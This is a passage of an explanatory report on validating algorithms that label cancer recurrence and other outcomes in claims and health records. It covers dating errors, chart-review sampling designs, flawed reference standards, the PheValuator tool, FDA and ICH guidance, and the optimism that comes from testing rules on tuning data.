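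The choice of source can move a date by more than a year. Kruithof, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance of Lung Cancer, Melanoma, and Renal Cell Cancer Diagnosis Information*, compared the date of first diagnosis in England's cancer registry with the dates in three other sets of coded records, none of them insurance claims. The table gives the share of patients whose two dates were within a month of each other:

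| Source | Lung cancer | Melanoma | Kidney cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | 86.8% | 96.9% | 73.2% |
| Hospital admissions | 69.8% | 46.8% | 50.5% |
| Cancer drug treatment | 23.5% | 2.5% | 11.0% |

For melanoma, 58.2% of the dates in the drug records were more than a year after the registry dates. Surgeons remove most early melanomas, and many patients need drugs only if the cancer spreads. An algorithm that dated melanoma from the first cancer drug would therefore often date the spread of the disease instead of its diagnosis.

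Rounding a date to the middle of the month adds a much smaller error, about 16 days at most if the month is correct. The American SEER registry gives researchers the month of diagnosis but not the day, so *Emergency department involvement in the diagnosis of cancer among older adults* looked in Medicare claims for the earliest code for the tumour site within a month on either side. It assumed the 15th for the 13.1% of patients without a usable claim. *Cholesterol and breast cancer risk*, a Japanese claims study, used the 15th for everyone.

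### The Alberta dating rule

Jung, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *New method for determining breast cancer recurrence-free survival*, added dates to three of the Alberta decision trees, using the same 598 patients and 121 recurrences. If a single event triggered the label, such as a second operation, the recurrence takes the date of that event. If the indicator covers a period, such as a new cluster of visits to a cancer centre, the recurrence takes the midpoint of that period. A cluster that ran from 1 March to 30 April would give 31 March. If the visits continued until the end of June, the midpoint would move to 30 April, even though the actual date of recurrence would be the same.

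Jung and colleagues compared these dates with the ones from chart review:

| Gap between the two dates | High sensitivity | High PPV | High accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 51 | 41 | 47 |
| 1 to 2 months | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 to 3 months | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 to 6 months | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| More than 6 months | 23 | 32 | 29 |
| Total | 121 | 121 | 121 |

The high-accuracy version, which the team recommends for survival analysis, dated 78 of the 121 recurrences (64.5%) to within three months. The last row contains 29 recurrences (24.0%).

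But the totals cannot all be dating results. Each column adds up to 121, while the three versions detected only 114, 91 and 103 recurrences. The missed recurrences have no date from the algorithm, yet they must be somewhere in the table, most likely in the last row. If they are all there, the results look different:

| | High sensitivity | High PPV | High accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed | 7 | 30 | 18 |
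| Detected, but more than 6 months off | 16 | 2 | 11 |
| Share of detected recurrences dated within 3 months | 75% | 80% | 76% |

On this reading, the high-PPV version is the best at dating the recurrences it finds, although it looks like the worst in the published table. Alternatively, the table may follow the rule Jung and colleagues used in their survival analysis, where they treated missed patients as free of recurrence until their last known date. In that case, a woman who died soon after an undetected recurrence could appear in one of the upper rows. Either way, the 24.0% is best read as "more than six months off or not found".

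The abstract adds to the confusion by pairing the 64.5% with the sensitivity and PPV of the high-sensitivity version. A reader of the abstract alone would think the algorithm found 94.2% of recurrences, but the version with the 64.5% figure found 85.1%.

### Accurate dates, but for which patients?

The Leeds ovarian cancer study seems to have done far better, but it measured dating accuracy only in patients whom the model had correctly identified as having relapsed. Coles and colleagues report that 94.4% of the relapses the random forest identified were within 60 days of one that chart reviewers had recorded. Logistic regression scored higher, at 97.1%, despite missing almost a quarter of the new episodes, because missed relapses don't count toward this figure.

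The Leeds models also had an easier task, which was to identify the first treatment of each new episode. The models' dates and the chart reviewers' dates therefore came from the same list of treatments, and the delay between finding a relapse and treating it did not count as an error. By this measure, 7 April would be a perfect date for Doreen's recurrence, even though her oncologist first suspected it five weeks earlier.

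In *Identification of recurrences in women diagnosed with early invasive breast cancer*, Probert, Dodwell and colleagues (2025) applied a set of rules to England's national registry, hospital and treatment records, again not insurance claims. They compared the results with those of a trial that had followed 1,930 women at clinic visits for up to ten years. The rules found 96.6% of the recurrences, but only 71.0% of those had a date within six months of the trial's. If a date further off than that counts as a miss, sensitivity falls to 68.6%.

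Part of the gap reflects a difference in definition, because the trial recorded when doctors first suspected a recurrence. That is unlikely to explain the 21.7% of detected recurrences whose dates were more than a year off. The rules mistook some reconstructive surgery in the first year for a recurrence, and the trial drug, zoledronic acid, for chemotherapy. If a woman had breast reconstruction in year one and a real recurrence in year six, her recurrence would count as detected but be dated five years early. When Probert and colleagues ignored most types of recurrence in the first year, the share of dates within six months rose to 76.3%. Among recurrences more than five years into the trial, it was 93.4%.

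### New disease or old?

A patient's claims start when she joins the insurer, so her first cancer code may refer to a tumour that doctors found years earlier. Researchers therefore distinguish incident cases, in which the disease is new, from prevalent cases, which include everyone who has it. To find incident cases, they again use a look-back period, or washout.

*Development and validation of a claims-based algorithm to identify incidents* (Inoue, Agatsuma and colleagues, 2024) did this for stomach cancer in Japan. The algorithm selects patients who received a specific treatment in a given month and had a stomach cancer code in that month or the five before it. It then removes anyone who had such a treatment in the previous six months, since that treatment is probably still going on, and anyone with a stomach cancer code 6 to 12 months earlier, since their cancer is probably not new. A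 code in the five months before treatment doesn't exclude a patient, because some patients wait months between their first code and their treatment.

In two validation groups, 90.0% and 95.9% of the patients labelled as new cases did have new cancers. But the test excluded people who had changed hospitals after their first treatment, the patients whose old cancer is most likely to look new in one hospital's bills.

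Breast cancer results from another Japanese study, VALIDATE-J, were much worse. de Luise, Sugiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of claims‐based algorithms for selected cancers in Japan*, compared claims from two hospitals with the hospitals' own cancer registries. The algorithm required a breast cancer code and a cancer treatment within a month of each other:

| | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
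| Prevalent cases | 86.4% | 67.6% |
| Incident cases | 59.9% | 12.5% |

The incident figures imply that the algorithm labelled about 664 women as new cases and that the registries confirmed about 398 of them. There were 3,185 new cases in total.

For incident cases, de Luise and colleagues changed two things at once. They required a look-back period of 12 months without cancer, and they required the claim and the registry entry to fall in the same month. A woman whom the registry recorded in April and the hospital first treated in May would count as an error, even if her cancer was new. Shortening the look-back to 6 months gave similar results, which suggests that its length was not the main problem. The figures don't show how much of the fall in PPV comes from old cancers and how much from mismatched months.

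Rules that depend on events after the index date cause a different problem. One of the three breast cancer definitions in *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* requires surgery or drug treatment within 90 days after the index date, or radiotherapy within 180. A woman who dies in the first week can rarely meet it, so everyone in the group has survived long enough to start treatment. Epidemiologists call this guaranteed survival "immortal time", and it makes a group look healthier than it is. To allow for it, the researchers counted deaths only from day 180 onward for all three definitions.

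### What date errors do to survival estimates

Jung and colleagues did not rely only on the error table. They also drew Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of patients who are still free of recurrence as time passes, and found that the curves from the algorithms and from chart review looked alike. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because early and late errors can cancel out. Suppose that five patients have recurrences at these times, in months after surgery:

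| Patient | True month | Algorithm's month | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 months late |
| B | 20 | 10 | 10 months early |
| C | 30 | 40 | 10 months late |
| D | 40 | 30 | 10 months early |
| E | 50 | 50 | None |

Both sets of dates have one recurrence each at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 months, so the two curves are identical, with a median of 30 months, even though four of the algorithm's five dates are wrong by ten months. Suppose that A and C took a new drug. Their cancer actually came back after 20 months on average, compared with about 37 for the others. The algorithm's dates give an average of 30 months in both groups, which would hide the drug's harm.

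In Alberta, errors in the labels themselves also largely offset each other. The high-accuracy version missed 18 recurrences but added 13 false ones, so its curve contains 116, close to the true 121. It estimated recurrence-free survival at 77.0 months, compared with 76.7 from chart review.

Jung and colleagues also used the log-rank test, which checks whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. None of the three versions differed significantly from chart review, but a non-significant result can mean that there were too few recurrences to reveal a difference. The standard test also assumes two separate groups of people. Here both curves came from the same 598 women, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The high-sensitivity version did not differ significantly from chart review (*p* = 0.117), yet its estimate was 72.4 months, and its 95% confidence interval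 (70.3–74.5) did not overlap with that of chart review (74.7–78.8).

That version also changed a conclusion about treatment. According to chart review, women who had chemotherapy had 0.57 times the recurrence rate of those who did not, but the interval (0.27 to 1.24) included 1, so there may have been no difference. With the algorithm's labels and dates, the ratio was 0.33 (interval 0.17 to 0.63), which made the difference look firmly established. Jung and colleagues point out that only ten women with a recurrence had not had chemotherapy, so a few errors could change the ratio substantially.

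The Leeds study is another reason to distrust these tests. Coles and colleagues compared each model's curves with chart review for the first five relapses. Logistic regression missed many episodes, yet its curve differed significantly from chart review only for the third relapse.

Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement error and bias in real-world oncology endpoints*, used a simulation to measure how far such errors can shift a result. They simulated 365 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose median progression-free survival was 34.2 months. This is the time from the start of treatment until the disease worsens or the patient dies. They then introduced different errors and repeated each simulation 1,000 times:

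| Errors introduced | Shift in the median | Runs with a significant log-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular check-ups | 0.7 months later | 5.3% |
| Half of true progressions found late or not at all | 13 months later | 88.2% |
| False early progression in 20% of patients without a true one | 6.4 months earlier | 56.8% |
| Late and false early progressions together | 4.8 months later | 15.9% |
| All of these | 5.9 months later | 27.6% |

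When late and false early progressions occurred together, the median was almost five months too long, but the log-rank test detected the error in only about one run in six. Adding the false progressions made the overall result look better even though it made the individual dates less accurate.

The 13-month shift depends on long delays. In the simulation, a missed progression typically came to light only after a delay as long as the median survival, unless the patient died first. *Quantitative bias analyses to address measurement error in time-to-event endpoints* (Ackerman, Gan and colleagues, 2026) later assumed delays of only one to two months and adjusted results from the health records of real myeloma patients. The median fell from 35.5 months to 32.8 with one method and 30.9 with another. Ackerman and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, but the interval around the 30.9-month estimate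 ran from about 4 to 49 months, which is too wide to rule out a large effect.

Evidence from real patients shows that a wrong median does not always come from wrong dates. Chappidi, Belue and colleagues (2025), in *From manual clinical criteria to machine learning algorithms*, dated the progression of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in 92 patients. They compared the clinicians' dates with three automated methods based on hospital records. The steroid method is the closest to what an insurer could do, because it uses only prescriptions:

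| Method | Patients with progression | Median time to progression | Median gap from the clinicians' date for the same patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 91 | 6.5 months | – |
| Steroid prescriptions | 58 | 11.8 months | 2.5 months later |
| Words in radiology reports | 73 | 3.6 months | 1.6 months earlier |
| Tumour volume on scans | 50 | 1.9 months | Almost none |

The scan method's median is less than a third of the clinicians', but for a typical patient its date was almost the same as theirs, and two-thirds of its dates were within two months of theirs. The medians differ mainly because they are based on different patients. The scans showed tumour growth in only 50 people, mostly those whose cancer progressed early, and the scan method's median excludes everyone else. More precise dates for those 50 would barely change that median.

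## How is the accuracy of a label measured, and what makes the measurement wrong?

Every accuracy figure given so far comes from a validation study, which compares an algorithm's labels with a better source for a limited number of patients. This comparison can go wrong. An algorithm that finds 60% of recurrences can appear to find 97%, depending on which charts the researchers read.

### From sample to result

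Researchers choose which patients to check, then establish what really happened to each one. The Alberta team read charts, the Japanese VALIDATE-J team used hospital cancer registries, and the English team that tested recurrence rules used a trial's follow-up records. Researchers then fill in the two-by-two table, calculate the measures and give each one a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much it could have varied by chance depending on which patients were sampled.

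Chart review involves many decisions that readers of the final table never see. Ehrenstein, Hellfritzsch and colleagues list the main ones in *Validation of algorithms in studies based on routinely collected health data*. The team has to decide which records would confirm the event, such as a bone scan for bone metastases, and how far before and after the coded date the reviewers should look. If reviewers checking Doreen's scan of 10 March looked only one week ahead, they would miss her biopsy of 24 March, classify her as free of recurrence, and count an algorithm's correct label as an error.

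The team also has to decide whether the same person should extract the facts from the chart and judge the case. In a drug safety study, separating the two jobs may be better because the judge can then work without knowing which drug the patient took. Ehrenstein and colleagues suggest a small pilot review to find such problems before the main review.

### Which charts to read

Suppose that 20,000 women have had breast cancer and that 1,000 of them have had a recurrence. An algorithm labels 800 women, of whom 600 really had one. Its true sensitivity is therefore 60%, its specificity 98.9% and its PPV 75%. A team that doesn't know this can afford to read 400 charts. The table shows what it would typically find, with counts rounded to whole patients:

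| Charts the team reads | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 women at random | 12 | 4 | 8 | 376 | 60% | 99% | 75% |
| 400 women with the label | 300 | 100 | – | – | Unknown | Unknown | 75% |
| 200 with a recurrence, 200 without | 120 | 2 | 80 | 198 | 60% | 99% | **98%** |
| 200 with the label, 200 without | 150 | 50 | 4 | 196 | **97%** | **80%** | 75% |

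The figures in bold are wrong, although nobody has misread a chart.

The random sample doesn't bias the estimate of sensitivity, but it contains only 20 women with a recurrence, so the confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. For a sample of a given size, the estimate is less precise when the disease is rarer. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, describe a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten patients with the disease, and if the algorithm found nine of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%.

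Reading only the charts of labelled women gives a precise PPV but doesn't show how many recurrences the algorithm missed. The PPV would still be 75% if the algorithm had missed 4,000 recurrences instead of 400. Ehrenstein and colleagues give the example of Denmark's national hospital registry, which captures only 11% of patients with obesity even though its codes for overweight and obesity have a PPV close to 90%.

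Sampling by true status is convenient when a registry or specialist clinic can supply a list of known cases. It measures sensitivity well, but half of the sampled women have had a recurrence, compared with 5% of the population, so there are far too few non-cases to produce a realistic number of false positives. The team can recalculate PPV if it knows how common recurrence is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

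This gives 76%, which is close to the true value. But the sample contained only two false positives. With one, the result would have been 86%, and with three, 68%.

The same distortion arises without deliberate sampling if the validation patients are at higher risk than the people the algorithm will later label. For example, the PPV of the high-sensitivity Alberta tree would fall from 79% to about 44% in a population where 5% of women had a recurrence, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

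Sampling by label is popular because it guarantees plenty of likely cases, but here it inflates sensitivity. The team has read a quarter of the labelled women's charts but only about 1% of the others, so it finds a much larger share of the correctly labelled recurrences than of the missed ones. To correct this, it can multiply the labelled counts by 4 (800/200) and the unlabelled counts by 96 (19,200/200). This raises the estimated number of missed recurrences to 384 and lowers sensitivity from 97% to 61%.

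Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because each missed recurrence in the sample now counts for 96 women. The team found four. If it had found two, it would have estimated a sensitivity of 76%, and if it had found six, it would have estimated 51%.

Bhasin and colleagues built a free online calculator for this correction. In their example, a team reads the charts of 50 of 100 labelled patients and 50 of 1,000 unlabelled ones. The team finds 49 true positives and 3 missed cases, which gives a raw sensitivity of 94.2%. Reweighting lowers this to 62.0%. The reported interval, 55.3% to 68.3%, looks far too narrow for a figure that depends on three missed cases. Their interval for NPV (83.8% to 97.9%) implies between 21 and 162 missed cases among the unlabelled patients, which would put sensitivity between about 38% and 82%.

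Reweighting matters less when the sample resembles the population. Wang and colleagues tested a sepsis algorithm on an intensive care registry in China by reading the charts of 100 labelled and 150 unlabelled patients, then reweighting the results to match the registry. This gave a sensitivity of 81.0%, compared with about 84% without reweighting. The difference was small because 40% of the sampled patients had the label, close to the 36% in the whole registry. Reweighting changes the result much more for a rare disease, and many researchers may have overlooked this. In a survey by the same group, more than half of the validation studies may have reported biased sensitivity and specificity.

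The number of charts a team needs depends on the measure. The 95% confidence interval for a percentage *p* from *n* patients is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To measure a PPV of about 75% to within five percentage points, the team needs about 290 labelled women. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% with the same precision, it needs about 370 women who have had a recurrence, and a random sample would have to include about 7,400 women to contain that many. The team needs the same number again for each age group or hospital type it reports separately. The larger sample needed for sensitivity is probably the main reason so many studies report only PPV.

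### When the reference standard is wrong

Ehrenstein and colleagues point out that a true gold standard, which would classify every patient correctly, rarely exists. Errors in the reference standard can make the algorithm look better than it is if the algorithm makes the same errors, and worse if it doesn't.

Suppose that reviewers can see only one hospital's charts, and that a fifth of the women with a recurrence had it diagnosed elsewhere. The reviewers would wrongly count 60 of the 300 true positives in the labelled sample as false positives, and the measured PPV would be 60% instead of 75%.

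When a label and the reference it is checked against share the same errors, the label looks more accurate than it is. *Intra-database validation of case-identifying algorithms using reconstituted electronic health records* tested an algorithm for relapse by asking a committee to judge 200 patients from records reconstructed from insurance claims. The committee agreed with 99 of the 104 relapse labels and all 96 non-relapse labels, for a PPV of 95% and an NPV of 100%. But both the algorithm and the committee would miss a relapse that left no trace in the claims. The study shows that the algorithm reproduces what experts would conclude from the claims, which is useful, but it can't show how often the claims are wrong. *Usefulness and caveats of real-world data for research on hypertension*, a review of Japanese data, warns that researchers often cite consistency checks within a single database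 as if they proved a definition valid.

Even a complete chart contains only what doctors looked for. Ehrenstein and colleagues use the example of QT prolongation, a heart rhythm abnormality that some drugs cause. In a trial, every participant has an electrocardiogram at the start and during follow-up. In ordinary care, doctors mostly order one for patients with symptoms, so many cases without symptoms never reach the chart. If doctors also watch patients on a new drug more closely, a larger share of cases will be recorded in that group than in the comparison group.

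Some teams can't check individual patients. *Exploring the potential of German claims data to identify incident lung cancer* instead compared the rate of new cases and the patients' age, stage and survival with cancer registry data. A large mismatch can reveal a badly wrong algorithm, but a close match is weaker evidence that the algorithm is right, because the total can be correct when false positives offset missed cases.

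If no source is clearly better than the others, researchers can measure how well the sources agree. They can also use latent class analysis, which estimates the accuracy of several algorithms from the pattern of agreement between them. Ehrenstein and colleagues cite a Canadian study that did this for three definitions of asthma. The method usually assumes that the algorithms' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when they all use the same bills.

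Reviewers also disagree with each other, and a high rate of agreement can hide this when the event is rare. Suppose that two doctors read 200 charts. Both find a recurrence in 8 patients, both find none in 184, and each finds one in 4 patients whom the other considers free of recurrence. They agree on 96% of the charts, but on only half of the 16 patients in whom either of them found a recurrence. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

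κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each doctor found a recurrence in 6% of patients, so they would agree by chance on 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of patients. Kappa is 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A reviewer who knows the algorithm's label may lean towards it in a doubtful case. Wang and colleagues originally proposed that reviewers should not know the label, but their expert panel considered the item unimportant and dropped it. This omission is strange, since hiding the label takes little effort and the reviewer's judgement matters most in doubtful cases.

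### Which measure matters for which study

The reason to favour high specificity for outcomes is simple arithmetic. Suppose that 10,000 people take a drug and 10,000 similar people don't, and that a side effect occurs in 2% of the first group and 1% of the second:

| Algorithm for the side effect | Cases labelled, drug | Cases labelled, no drug | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
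| Perfect | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 points |
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 100% | 120 | 60 | 2.0 | 0.6 points |
| Sensitivity 100%, specificity 98% | 396 | 298 | 1.3 | 0.98 points |

Missing 40% of the cases in both groups leaves the ratio unchanged. False positives, however, add almost the same number of cases to each group, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Even with a specificity of 98%, the group without the drug has 198 false cases and only 100 true ones. For a rare outcome, specificity therefore has to be extremely close to 100%.

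Low sensitivity still shrinks the risk difference, so a doctor would underestimate how many patients the drug harms. *Accuracy of heart failure ascertainment using routinely collected healthcare data*, a review of routine records used in trials, adds that the study loses statistical power because it has fewer events to analyse. The ratio stays correct only if the algorithm misses the same share of cases in both groups. If it found 80% of the cases among people on the drug and 60% among the others, the ratio would rise to 2.7.

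A PPV can therefore help researchers estimate specificity in drug studies. In the breast cancer example, 4% of the women had the label and a quarter of those labels were false, so false positives made up 1% of all the women. As long as recurrence is uncommon, specificity must be about 99%, and the team can work this out without reading unlabelled women's charts. It would still need a separate PPV for each treatment group to know whether the errors were equally common in both.

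Other uses need different compromises. Ehrenstein and colleagues discuss a study of blood thinners in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Prescription records don't show why a patient takes the drug. Requiring a hospital diagnosis makes it much more likely that the patients have the condition, but hospital patients tend to be more severely ill, so the results may not apply to everyone else. To find patients who should have had a treatment but didn't, researchers need a high NPV, because they have to trust that a missing prescription record means no treatment.

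Sensitivity can also matter for confounders, the other differences between groups that a study tries to adjust for. The Danish obesity codes have a PPV near 90%, but they miss most patients with obesity. A study that used these codes to adjust for obesity would count those patients as not having it, so most of the confounding would remain.

### How often do researchers check?

In the early 2010s, the FDA's Mini-Sentinel project, a forerunner of its current drug safety monitoring system, commissioned reviews of the algorithms available for 15 health outcomes. *Methods for systematic reviews of administrative database studies capturing health outcomes* (McPheeters and Sathe, 2013) reports that the reviewers screened more than 5,600 abstracts and full papers and found nearly 260 eligible studies. These studies used a US or Canadian administrative database and reported how they identified cases.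 Only 45 of them, about one in six, reported any validation. Most of the 45 calculated a PPV from medical records.

Researchers have done many more validation studies since then and set up public libraries of algorithms, so a team can look for a tested definition before writing its own. But *A Systematic Review to Summarize and Critically Appraise Existing Phenotype Libraries* found that many definitions in these libraries still lack formal validation. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only about a quarter of studies used a validated algorithm, which also suggests that validation has not become routine.

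### PheValuator: a model in place of the chart reviewer

*PheValuator* (Swerdel, Hripcsak and Ryan, 2019) proposed a way to estimate all four measures without reading any charts. It cites a review of 33 validation studies of heart attack algorithms. All 33 reported PPV, but only 11 reported sensitivity and 5 reported specificity. The charts that researchers obtain can also be unrepresentative. In 17 studies that needed patients' consent to see their records, the patients whose records researchers obtained differed significantly from the others.

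Their tool replaces the reviewer's yes or no with a probability from a statistical model. For heart attack, it works like this:

1. It selects people who almost certainly had a heart attack, because their records contain at least five heart attack codes, two or more of them from hospital stays. It also selects people with no such code, and mixes the two groups in proportion to the estimated prevalence.
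2. It trains a logistic regression model to tell them apart using age, sex and the rest of their records, including other diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests. The model can't use the heart attack codes that defined the groups.
3. It applies the model to a large random sample, about two million people in the biggest databases, and gives each person a probability of having had a heart attack.
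4. It runs the algorithm under test on the same people and fills in the two-by-two table with fractions. A labelled person with a probability of 0.72 adds 0.72 to the true positives and 0.28 to the false positives. An unlabelled person with a probability of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the false negatives and 0.98 to the true negatives.

Suppose an algorithm labels five people as having a disease, and their probabilities of having it are 0.99, 0.72, 0.22, 0.15 and 0. The true positives add up to 2.08 and the false positives to 2.92, so the PPV is 42%.

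Swerdel and colleagues ran the tool on four insurance claims databases and one health record database. They compared its average PPVs with those that earlier studies had obtained from charts for similar algorithms:

| Algorithm | PPV from charts | Average PPV from PheValuator |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack code, hospital stay of 3 to 180 days | 88.4% | 62.6% |
| Heart attack as the main diagnosis in hospital | 86.0% | 69.9% |
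| Stroke code, hospital stay of at least 3 days | 87.4% | 59.9% |
| Chronic kidney disease, diagnosis codes only | 62.9% | 71.6% |

If the chart reviews are right, the heart attack and stroke estimates are 16 to 28 points too low. Swerdel and colleagues call their estimates conservative and note that the chart studies used older data from different populations, which could explain some of the gap.

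The tool's advantage is that it also estimates sensitivity. For an algorithm that required chronic kidney disease to be the main reason for a hospital stay, PPV was between 84% and 91% in every group of patients tested, but sensitivity ranged from 4% to 25%. A researcher who saw only the PPVs would have concluded that the algorithm worked about equally well in every group.

Swerdel, Schuemie and Ryan (2021), in *PheValuator 2.0*, then divided each record into time windows and let the model use the disease's own codes, provided that they came after the codes that had defined the near-certain cases. For the algorithm with heart attack as the main hospital diagnosis, this change raised the estimated PPVs from 47–71% to 85–92%, depending on the database, while chart review gave 86%. Swerdel, Schuemie and colleagues (2022), in *PheValuator 2.0*, report a larger test of 90 algorithms for 19 conditions,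 in which the tool's estimates of PPV and specificity differed from those of earlier validation studies by less than 5%.

This result is impressive for a method that needs no charts, but it is little evidence that the method estimates sensitivity well, and sensitivity is the measure for which researchers most need an alternative to chart review. Agreement on specificity is also easy to achieve for a rare disease, because almost any reasonable algorithm has a specificity close to 100%. And the team revised the tool after it fell short of chart-review results, including those of the heart attack study it later matched, so some of the improvement may be specific to those comparisons.

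The bigger worry is that the tool and the algorithm under test make the same mistakes, because both start from diagnosis codes. Suppose that 100 people have chronic kidney disease, that doctors have never diagnosed 40 of them, and that an algorithm finds 48 of the other 60. Its true sensitivity is 48%. But the tool's model was trained on examples of kidney disease from patients with many codes and treatments, so it would give the 40 undiagnosed people a probability near zero of having the disease. The estimated sensitivity would then be close to 80% (48 of 60).

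Swerdel and colleagues found signs of this problem. Among people whose laboratory tests repeatedly showed poor kidney function, their original tool counted about 37% as not having the disease, and they acknowledged that some of these people may have been undiagnosed. The results also depended on how strictly they defined a near-certain case. For atrial fibrillation, requiring ten codes instead of two raised the estimated sensitivity of the same algorithms and lowered their PPV.

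The first version of PheValuator excluded the disease's own codes to avoid circular reasoning. Including them in the new version made the PPVs more realistic, but the model now shares more evidence with the algorithms it evaluates. For example, it is more likely to treat a "rule-out" code as a real heart attack. PheValuator is therefore safer to use for comparing several algorithms in one database, or for detecting that an algorithm performs differently in another, than for determining how many patients the codes miss.

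*CohortDiagnostics* describes a tool that compares the overall characteristics of labelled patients across databases. A strange age pattern or a sudden jump in cases can reveal a faulty code list, but the comparison doesn't measure how accurate the labels are.

### What the guidance asks for

Formal guidance on labelling algorithms is recent. *A review of stakeholder recommendations for defining fit-for-purpose real-world evidence algorithms* searched the publications of regulators and payers up to April 2021 and found no single, comprehensive regulatory source. Three documents now cover most of the subject. Wang and colleagues' DEVELOP-RCD guidance contains 13 recommendations, which 20 outside experts reviewed. The recommendations explain how to look for an existing algorithm, develop and validate a new one, and assess its effect on a study's results. Ehrenstein and colleagues, all members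 of the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, set out general principles. The FDA's 2024 guidance on health records and claims is not legally binding, but companies that submit studies to the agency have good reason to follow it.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ehrenstein and colleagues | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Represent the target population, or correct for the sampling method | Choose a design that can estimate the measures the study needs | Use a large, representative sample of the study's own patients |
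| Reference standard | Check that it is accurate and complete | Plan the chart review in detail and test it first | Justify the choice and interpret results cautiously if it is flawed |
| Measures | Report all four, with 95% intervals | Give priority to those that matter for the study | Specify them in advance in the protocol |
| Algorithms from elsewhere | Consider testing them in the new setting | Don't assume that they are equally accurate | Prefer ones tested recently in the same data source and similar patients |
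| Effect on results | Estimate or correct the bias, and try other algorithms | Quantify the likely bias | Quantify the likely bias |

The FDA also describes how much checking a study might need. The most rigorous option is to verify the true status of every patient, which is rarely possible in a large study. A less demanding option is to verify only the patients whom the algorithm labels as cases. For an outcome, this removes the false positives that bias a risk ratio towards 1. It leaves the missed cases, but these bias the ratio much less if they are equally common in both groups. The least demanding option is to measure the algorithm's accuracy in a sample and accept the remaining errors. The FDA suggests this may be enough when errors are unlikely to change the conclusion, for example because the expected effect is large.

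Regulators have since agreed on common principles for drug safety studies that use routine health data. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M14 Guideline on general principles on planning, designing, analysing, and reporting* (2025) took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. The FDA issued its own version on 4 March and withdrew its 2013 guidance on safety studies, according to RegASK's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Non-Interventional Studies Using Real-World Data*.

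Another recent change may make validation harder. The FDA has opened the way for companies to use large databases of de-identified patients, including insurance claims, in their submissions. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the agency as saying that it can evaluate a study even if the company could not obtain data on individual participants. The company should explain how this affects the evidence. But a company that can't see individual records can't compare them with patients' charts unless the database's owner does it for them. Otherwise, the company would have to rely on accuracy figures from other patients, which the 2024 guidance treats as a second choice.

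## Why were many methods tested on the data used to tune them?

Even if a team chooses the right charts and reads them correctly, it can overstate an algorithm's accuracy in new patients by testing it on the same patients used to tune it. If researchers pick a 365-day treatment gap because it worked best in 598 women, and then measure accuracy in the same women, the result will partly reflect luck. The patients whose known outcomes guided such choices are the tuning data. Optimism is the amount by which accuracy in the tuning data exceeds accuracy in new patients.

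### Four ways to test an algorithm

| Test | Who supplies the score | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tuning data | The patients who shaped the algorithm | How closely the algorithm fits them | Accuracy in anyone else |
| Held-out split | Patients from the same source, set aside before tuning | Accuracy in new patients from that source | Accuracy elsewhere |
| Cross-validation | Every patient in turn, scored by a version tuned without them | How well the tuning method works in that source | Accuracy elsewhere |
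| External validation | Patients from another place, period or data system | Whether accuracy holds up in that setting | Accuracy in a third setting |

Held-out splits and cross-validation are both forms of internal validation. A split is easy to understand, but the charts set aside for testing cannot be used to tune the algorithm. In cross-validation, the rotation that the Leeds ovarian cancer team used, each chart is used for tuning in some rounds and for testing in another. But each round produces a slightly different algorithm, so the average score describes the tuning method rather than any one algorithm. Teams usually then tune a final version on all the patients, which leaves none for testing that version.

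External validation is the most demanding test, and it counts only if the algorithm stays unchanged. None of the four tests can fix a faulty reference standard, because the test patients' charts can have the same gaps as other patients' charts.

### How choosing the best rule inflates its score

Suppose a team has the charts of 20 women with a recurrence and writes 20 candidate rules that differ in their codes, time gaps and treatment conditions. Suppose also that every rule would find 80% of recurrences in the long run, that all produce equally few false positives, and that the rules tend to miss different women.

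An average rule will find 16 of the 20 recurrences. By chance, some will find 14 and others 18 or 19. The team picks the rule that finds the most, typically about 19, and reports a sensitivity of 95%. In new patients, the same rule finds 80% of recurrences, a 15-point difference known as optimism.

The table shows the average score of the winning rule when the team tries different numbers of rules on different numbers of recurrences. The true sensitivity is 80% throughout.

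| Candidate rules | Scored on 20 recurrences | Scored on 200 recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 85% |

Optimism is therefore greater when there are more choices and fewer true events. The total number of patients can be misleading, because a sample of 10,000 women with 20 recurrences has only 20 cases for measuring sensitivity.

Real candidate rules share many codes and tend to miss the same women, so luck matters less when comparing 20 of them than it does in this example. But a program that learns from data can compare far more than 20 rules. The Alberta breast cancer team tried three time windows. If it had chosen one separately for each of its six timed indicators, there would have been 729 combinations before the program made its first split.

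If the team had set aside another 20 women with a recurrence, the winning rule would have found about 16 of them, showing clearly that the result on the tuning data was too optimistic. With only 20 women, though, this test is imprecise, and the rule could easily find anywhere from 13 to 19. The team can also use these women only once, because if it tries all 20 rules on them and reports the best result, they become tuning data too.

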